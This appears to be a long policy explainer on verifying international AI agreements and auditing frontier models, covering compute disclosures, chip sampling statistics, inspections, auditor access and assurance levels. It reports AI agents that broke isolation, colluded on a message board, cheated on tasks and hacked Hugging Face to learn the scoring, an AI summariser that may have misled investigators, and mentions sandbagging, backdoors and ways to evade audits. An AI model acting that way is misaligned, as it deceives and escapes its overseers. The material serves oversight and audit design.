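Each disclosure would list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had labelled as something other than capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5 per cent of the compute under that label actually went to capabilities work, the sample would have about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

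Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure, but this figure does not come from a trial. Two of the evasions that worry them most are doing capabilities work on another company's chips and labelling capabilities work as something else. Both can happen without outright lying, and staff might also deceive their own managers. On their group's blog, they say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

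Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. They discuss a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities work. If the error is 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that appeared to be at the cap could be using 21 per cent. At a company with a million H100s, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Disclosures with this error could show that a company had cut its research sharply, but could not rule out a single forbidden training run.

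Dean and Larsen would start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves.

Auditors have their own interests. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers in American AI exports, with oversight matched to the risk. The consultancy helped design the controlled computing environment of the Emirati company G42, and it tells readers to weigh its analysis with that interest in mind.

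### Checking a random sample

No auditor can repeat everything a large data centre does, so auditors have to check a sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the approach on which later proposals for sampling chips build. It has three stages:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
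- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
- Inspectors monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

An inspector who retrieves a snapshot would ask which declared training run it came from. The inspector could test the answer by taking the weights that the developer saved shortly before the snapshot, repeating the next short stretch of training with the recorded code and data, and checking whether the result matches the snapshot. A snapshot that matches no declared run needs an explanation. Shavit's design excludes consumer devices and aims to keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential.

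If 2 per cent of the chips are breaking the rules, one random check has a 98 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 114 checks all miss is 0.98¹¹⁴, or about 10 per cent, so 114 checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. The general formula is:

checks needed = log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(1 − share of chips breaking the rules)

| Share breaking the rules | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
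|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Halving the share roughly doubles the work, and so does raising the confidence from 90 to 99 per cent.

The size of the site hardly affects the number of checks needed once the site is much larger than the sample. If 2 per cent of chips are in violation, inspectors need about 114 checks whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But 2 per cent is 200 chips at the smaller site and 2,000 at the larger one. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 200 H100s would need four years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while 2,000 would need about five months. To detect 200 offending chips among 100,000, inspectors would need about 1,150 checks. An inspectorate should therefore first decide how many chips could do serious harm, then work out what share of each site that is.

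The formula assumes that the holder cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose, and that every check on an offending chip reveals the violation. If a check works only half the time, inspectors need 230 checks instead of 114. If 2 per cent of the chips do forbidden work on only one day in ten, a check of a random chip at a random moment has a 0.2 per cent chance of catching it, and inspectors again need about 1,150 checks. Shavit's snapshots help because they let inspectors collect evidence from many moments in a single visit.

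False alarms also become more likely as the number of checks grows. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a compliant chip, 114 checks at a compliant site have a 68 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An inspectorate needs a second, more careful test before it accuses anyone.

Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a sampling system that rival states could add to existing data centres. According to the forum version of the draft, devices on the network cables would capture evidence, and the operator would commit to its records before knowing which ones inspectors would choose. An operator can do this by giving inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each record, which does not reveal the contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them. Inspectors would then examine a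 random selection of records on computers with no outside connection. The two sides would also have to agree in advance how to investigate an anomaly until they could attribute it to technical error or cheating.

A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts its use of AI agents to look for forbidden work. The agents might flag so many innocent jobs that a cheat could persuade inspectors to ignore a forbidden one. The commenter says a fixed limit on FLOP or a list of approved models would leave less to argue about.

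For inference, a mathematical proof can replace the rerun. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Its designers built it to reveal nothing about the weights to whoever checks the proof, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary multi-core processor.

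Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as answering normally, so proving every reply would be impractical. Proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7 per cent. The proofs would confirm that the company was serving the declared model on the sampled requests, but would not show what its other chips were doing.

### Monitoring between visits

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of chips running for several months. They call these "layers" and drew them up from existing research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. The first three use technology:

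- Security features inside the chips log traces of what the chips do.
- Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure quantities such as power use, to check that the declared jobs add up to the total.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to verify compliance largely on its own, so that a violator would have to defeat all six.

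The layers have different weaknesses. Security features in the chips could give inspectors the clearest view, but both sides would have to trust the chips' supplier, and operators might need to replace older chips. Taps and sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but engineers still have to design suitable devices and protect them from tampering. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but how well they would work is uncertain.

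The layers are also not fully independent, because both the taps and the sensors would probably send their data to small computing clusters that both sides had secured. Someone who compromised those clusters could defeat two layers at once.

The MIRI draft treaty relies heavily on continuous monitoring at declared sites. It lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, operators' declarations, and reruns of declared work at the inspectorate's own facility. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

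Under the draft, the inspectorate would vary its inspections according to how likely a cluster is to run AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A company's training cluster is very likely to run AI work and usually not very sensitive, so inspectors could ask for full records and rerun samples. A military supercomputer that simulates weather might be sensitive but unlikely to run AI work, so power readings and network measurements might be enough. A military AI cluster is the hardest case because it is both sensitive and very likely to run AI work. A technical secretariat would choose the methods, so an operator, unlike a nuclear fuel factory, could not calculate in advance how much inspection it would face.

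The draft does set numerical limits for which sites it covers. Scher and colleagues express the 16-chip threshold as a TPP of 253,184, and a cluster is monitored if it exceeds either that figure or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s would exceed the memory limit, although their combined speed is only about that of five H100s.

Other proposals have much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only four of which specify thresholds. Miotti's would require licensing or monitoring of installed capacity above 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Aguirre's above 10¹⁸. These are the peak speeds of about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Each would ban capacity above 100 times its own threshold. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips, so the methods suit these limits better than they suit MIRI's limit.

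### Visits at short notice

Surprise is more useful for checking workloads than for counting hardware, because an operator can stop a forbidden job in minutes but can't move 10,000 chips that quickly. A day or two of notice before a hardware count does little harm if cameras cover the doors. For a workload check, the operator has to preserve its logs as soon as it hears that inspectors are coming, and fingerprints of earlier logs would reveal later changes. On arrival, inspectors need the right to compare serial numbers with the inventory, choose which jobs to rerun and question the staff.

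Visits alone are an inefficient way to catch short training runs. If a forbidden run lasts 30 days and inspectors arrive on random days, four visits a year have about a 29 per cent chance of catching it, and 12 visits about 64 per cent. Inspectors would need 27 visits a year to reach 90 per cent. Scheduled visits every 30 days would always fall during the run, but the operator would know when to pause it.

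This is a strong argument for combining occasional visits with monitoring, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to inspect each other. The data describe how treaties organised inspections, but do not establish that the more common arrangements caught more violations.

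The proposed AI inspectorate would resemble the OPCW, with industry taking part, but its first source of evidence would be a worldwide monitoring network that collected data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with data that companies chose to share. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others if the data looked abnormal or a member state asked. The proposed automatic trigger for challenge inspections would need a low rate of false alarms, because each false alarm would send inspectors into a foreign data centre.

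Under an agreement between just the United States and China, the two states might inspect each other. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, states did so in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

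Either kind of inspectorate would struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, and already loses experienced people as a result. An AI inspectorate could have technicians do the counting and reserve its few specialists for unusual workloads.

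### Protecting trade and military secrets

Managed access is harder in a data centre than at a chemical plant, where the host can cover a machine and still let inspectors take a sample. In a data centre, the weights, code and customer data that the operator wants to protect are in the same memory and logs that inspectors want to check. Most proposals therefore put a computer between the inspectors and the protected data.

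*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to do this. The first is "confidential computing", a feature of some Nvidia chips. It can ensure that a protected part of the chip runs only code both sides have approved, without giving either side the other's data, but existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. The second is a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors can rerun a sample of the work and take away only the result. Building one would be difficult, because each side would need to be confident that the other could not steal anything from it.

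Inspectors can also restrict what the chips can do, which reduces the need to look at the work itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours a limit on data entering and leaving a group of, say, 128 chips. The limit would let text answers through but block the much larger exchanges needed for training across many groups. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes a token, the group needs to send about half a megabyte a second. At that speed, the 200-gigabyte exchange in the earlier example of joint training would take four and a half days.

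Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limit, but they would not have to read any code. 128 H100s could still train a model on their own. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in just over two days and 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months. The limit would therefore be enough for a rule about frontier training runs, but not for the much lower thresholds in the MIRI draft.

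Military sites might accept a similar restriction on number formats, which the MIRI draft also allows. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones. If inspectors could confirm that the chips were locked to the 64-bit format, they would learn little about the simulation. The restriction would not help with military AI, for which governments would have to let inspectors see more or accept less certainty.

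Some critics object to the monitoring itself. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to people who called Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, "Orwellian". Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. The article compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, secure their stock and submit to inspection, but have not made the drug expensive.

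The comparison works well for inventories and visits, which involve a limited number of companies. It works less well for the plan's software, which would eventually let either government halt the chips, because pharmacy inspectors cannot disable every pharmacy in a foreign country. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could concentrate power and expose sensitive information, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They would also limit monitoring to large-scale compute and vet the taps and sensors closely.

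### Are the hardware checks ready?

Most of the specialised verification technology is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about data centres, saying that checks on them could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It proposes installing special verification hardware at each site and building a jointly verified data centre for private calculations.

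*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres restart. David says he is not an expert, but the MIRI draft leads to the same result because it requires chips that inspectors cannot verify to be switched off. Some agreements are therefore still possible without good tools, but they would be much more disruptive because a shutdown also stops harmless inference.

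*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and audit whether they are capabilities research. This would reduce the number of jobs that inspectors need to see, but the largest jobs are the ones companies and governments most want to keep secret. The article disputes the sceptics' view that countries would refuse checks that exposed their secrets, and that any checks that protected the secrets would, in the near term, be too weak to stop a hostile government from cheating.

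This dilemma matters less when a national regulator inspects a company than when two rival states inspect each other. A regulator can fine the company, question its staff under oath and seize its records, so it can manage with weaker hardware checks. The purpose of the agreement matters too. Daley thinks two rivals might accept limited monitoring that only warns each about the other's large training runs, while both continue development. He considers this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, and one that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to accept.

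Governments can also pay for better tools before they decide whether to use them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Baker and colleagues suggest public and philanthropic funding, voluntary trials at companies, and contests in which outside teams try to defeat the proposed checks.

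## How much of a model an auditor may see

An inspector can learn from chip counts and workload records that a company trained a large model, but not whether the model can help someone build a weapon. An auditor answers that question by testing the model and examining how the company controls it. The answer depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see, and in most places the company decides this.

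### From black box to white box

With black-box access, the auditor sends the model prompts and reads its replies, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. The results therefore depend on how well the auditor chooses the prompts.

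Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. To write each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who sees only replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An auditor who sees the probabilities can calculate the answer's probability in a single query, by feeding the answer to the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for an exact wording, so an auditor who does not know what to look for still has to sample.

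A grey-box auditor may also fine-tune the model. If a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, fine-tuning can help show whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse.

White-box access covers all of a model's internals, including its weights. The auditor can read and change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer, and search them for patterns associated with lying. These methods sometimes reveal behaviour that no prompt brought out, such as sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. The evidence for this comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

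The access labels are not fully settled. Charnock and colleagues count logits as grey-box access, while another framework from the same month puts them in its lowest level, black-box access. A contract or law should therefore list the exact tools an auditor will receive.

### Versions, records, people and time

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and replies. An auditor who tests only the version customers use will often see just refusals, and so learn little about what the model could do if someone got around these safeguards. Auditors therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch the classifiers off. They also need the customer version to test how well the safeguards work.

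Documents help an auditor decide what to test. A company might disclose only which topics it removed from the training data. It could go further by disclosing how much dangerous material got past its filters, or by letting the auditor run controlled searches of the data. The company's own test reports can show whether it published only its best results. The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, can explain why the model refused a question in one test and answered it in another.

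Some risks have more to do with the company than with any model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe four kinds of information that a company's internal auditors could use:

- structural, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and the design of controls
- operational, such as incident records and staff interviews
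- technical, such as logs, code and model tests

An organisation chart shows who has the power to stop a release, and an interview can show whether that person has ever used it. Internal auditors report to the board and can see secrets with less risk of a leak, but they are less independent than outsiders.

Auditors can use only as much of this access as they have time for. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with less than about three weeks usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period can delay a release, and the company may change the model in the meantime, so that the auditor is testing a version that won't be released.

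An auditor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one resource with another. For example, access to token probabilities gives firmer results from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use to an auditor with only a week to read them. Even a complete description of the training data is a poor substitute for white-box access when the auditor is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

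Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, chains of thought and the ability to switch classifiers off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk new models |
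| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling settings and classifier responses | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, and direct access to classifiers | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

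Charnock and colleagues interpret the levels as corresponding to the EU Code's three standards of best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They say the Code, which asks for "appropriate" access, leaves room for disagreement. They believe companies could already provide AL2, but a company that gives its evaluators one week does not meet even the time requirement of AL1.

### Four levels of assurance

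An access level describes what an auditor sees, but the reader of an audit report also needs to know how far to trust its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The two scales are numbered similarly but measure different things. A month of white-box testing could meet most of AL3, but would be far too short for AAL-3, which takes years.

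| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with logits and chains of thought; some documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take more skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
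| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records; safety documents; staff from several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled; selective use of test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several colluding parties; tampered hardware supplies | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
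| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; several independent teams; short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-4 audit has to work even if a company with ample resources is trying hard to cheat, which is why Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to check an agreement between them. The two later dates in the table were based on the assumption that heavy investment would begin soon.

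They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue.

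Above AAL-1, the audit covers progressively more of the company, because a correct finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. The auditor may approve the public product while staff use a more dangerous version internally. The company may give the approved model a new tool the following week. It may also protect its public service well but keep the weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. An audit at AAL-2 or above therefore needs some continuing checks that the company is still using the system the auditor examined.

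The framework comes from people with a stake in the subject. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute founded in January 2026 to promote such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organizations that evaluate models. The framework's case for deeper access still needs evidence that such access makes audits more accurate.

### Testing how much access helps

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this by simulating auditors. Each was a small neural network, called a probe, that learned to carry out one audit task. The experiments varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. Probe size represents the auditor's computing power, not the training compute of the audited model. Every combination ran 64 times.

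| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small prediction models | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small prediction models | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | Four open-weight language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | The first hidden layer the probe could see |

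A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. Deeper access reduced the average error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because anyone with enough of the model's outputs can calculate the averages.

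In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is still a weak test, although the average includes probes with very few queries.

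The lie-detection experiments used models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the average score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's, because probes could already detect most of the Google model's lies from the text of its replies.

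A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could therefore offer an auditor more queries instead. The extra queries would be a good substitute in a fairness audit, but useless in the manipulation audit if the auditor still saw only final predictions. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set access, data and computing power together for each audit objective.

The experiments differ greatly from a frontier audit. The models in the first two tasks made yes-or-no predictions from five numbers. The researchers trained the probes on answers they had already labelled as honest or dishonest, and a real auditor seldom has such labelled answers. None of the tasks tested for dangerous capabilities, and none gave the probe access to weights, training data or company documents, or allowed each question to depend on the last answer. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in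 which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

The lie detectors also generalized poorly from their training data, which came from models instructed to lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on kinds they had not seen, and on one kind they did no better than guessing for two of the models. Extra transcripts often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the first kind of lie. Human evaluators have the same difficulty, and more access alone will not solve it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure evaluators learn much from their results beyond the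 specific settings they tested.

### What laws and pledges provide

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if the Commission is investigating systemic risk. The Commission may request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power applies to investigations of particular models and does not give every outside auditor a right of access.

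The Code of Practice covers more routine audits, but only for companies that have signed it. Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate time, access and information. For monitoring after release, Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to their chains of thought. The Code also calls for companies to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management works, a job that Gomez and colleagues would give to internal audit.

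In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315, which AVERI supported, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor can check much of a company's compliance from records and interviews, so a legal duty to commission an audit may not give the auditor deep access to the model. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would also require audits of frontier companies, but it is not law.

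Most other access depends on the company's consent. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies voluntarily pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Testing by the US government under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators are in a weak position when dealing with the companies they assess. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

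Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in September, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, soon endorsed it. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Embedded evaluators could follow decisions as managers make them, which a visitor on a three-week contract can't do. But they would also depend on the company for their passes, data and desks.

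### Six days at OpenAI

One outside inquiry in 2026 shows how such terms work in practice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

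METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, many of which were impossible, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

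No outsider could have learned this by prompting a public model. The team had about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw chains of thought, questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and used OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off for its analysis. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts it had selected, then provided a broader, partly overlapping set of 1,196 after the team pointed out gaps.

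The restrictions were considerable:

- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response were all out of scope.
- The investigators could not query the internal model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents, as Goyal and colleagues point out.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, whereas the private report had more than 100.

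Accounts differ slightly on the period the inquiry covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI limited it to 7–13 July. According to METR, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from the final week.

The investigators had only six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 300 tokens a minute, a person would need about 110 hours to read one of two million. They therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that the team did not notice for some time. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had been running the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the team about what the attacking agents had done.

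The inquiry does not fully match any assurance level. Raw logs and staff interviews are typical of AAL-2, but six days is less than even AAL-1 requires, and the investigators did not examine how OpenAI manages risk. METR itself calls the inquiry an excellent precedent for independent investigation. Sharing evidence early is a good precedent, but letting the company under investigation set the questions is a poor one.

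It was also voluntary. Goyal and colleagues report that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

### Theft and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about what auditors might take or leak. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Even grey-box access can reveal part of a model's design. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its last hidden layer has 8,000 numbers. The model calculates all 100,000 logits from those 8,000 numbers, so an auditor who collects slightly more than 8,000 full sets of logits can work out the size of the layer.

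A competitor would gain far more from the weights or the training methods than from that figure. Other material is dangerous no matter who gets it. A criminal could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, or use an auditor's list of successful tricks to get past the safeguards on the public version. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

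Auditors reply that if a company shows them only the finished product, the public has to take its word for everything else. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk with methods from other industries. Their recommendations include ordinary security measures such as temporary accounts, file access logs, and confidentiality agreements. In mergers, a "clean team" may study a rival's secrets if its members take no part in decisions where they could use them. An AI auditor could likewise have two people read the training recipe on the company's premises and share only their conclusions with the rest of the team.

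The most practical way to give an auditor access to the model itself is through a controlled remote interface. The auditor requests activations or starts a fine-tuning run, and the company runs the job on its own servers, where the weights stay. This prevents simple copying, though a determined auditor could still try to reconstruct parts of the model from the results. The auditor also has to trust the company to connect the interface to the model it has deployed. At AAL-2, auditors would check this by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models.

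Confidential computing, which some have proposed for data-centre inspections, could also hide the auditor's tests from the company and the company's model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on H100s using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them for large models.

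Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise documents too sensitive for auditors to read. The Hugging Face inquiry shows the risk of relying heavily on such summaries. The inquiry's AI assistants sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. An auditor who cannot read the originals would have little chance of noticing such errors.

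Some safeguards protect the company at the expense of the audit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic, OpenAI and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work. An observer might deter theft, but would also learn the auditor's tests, and the company could then train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments so that the company cannot watch. Another measure under discussion would stop an embedded evaluator from working at two companies at once. This would limit the spread of secrets but also make each evaluator more dependent on one company.

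### Who controls the findings

An auditor with full access to a model may still be unable to publish its findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI called for editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

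Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval of the full text, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Redacting confidential information can remove evidence of risk, because a description of how a company trained an unsafe model may be a trade secret and also explain what went wrong.

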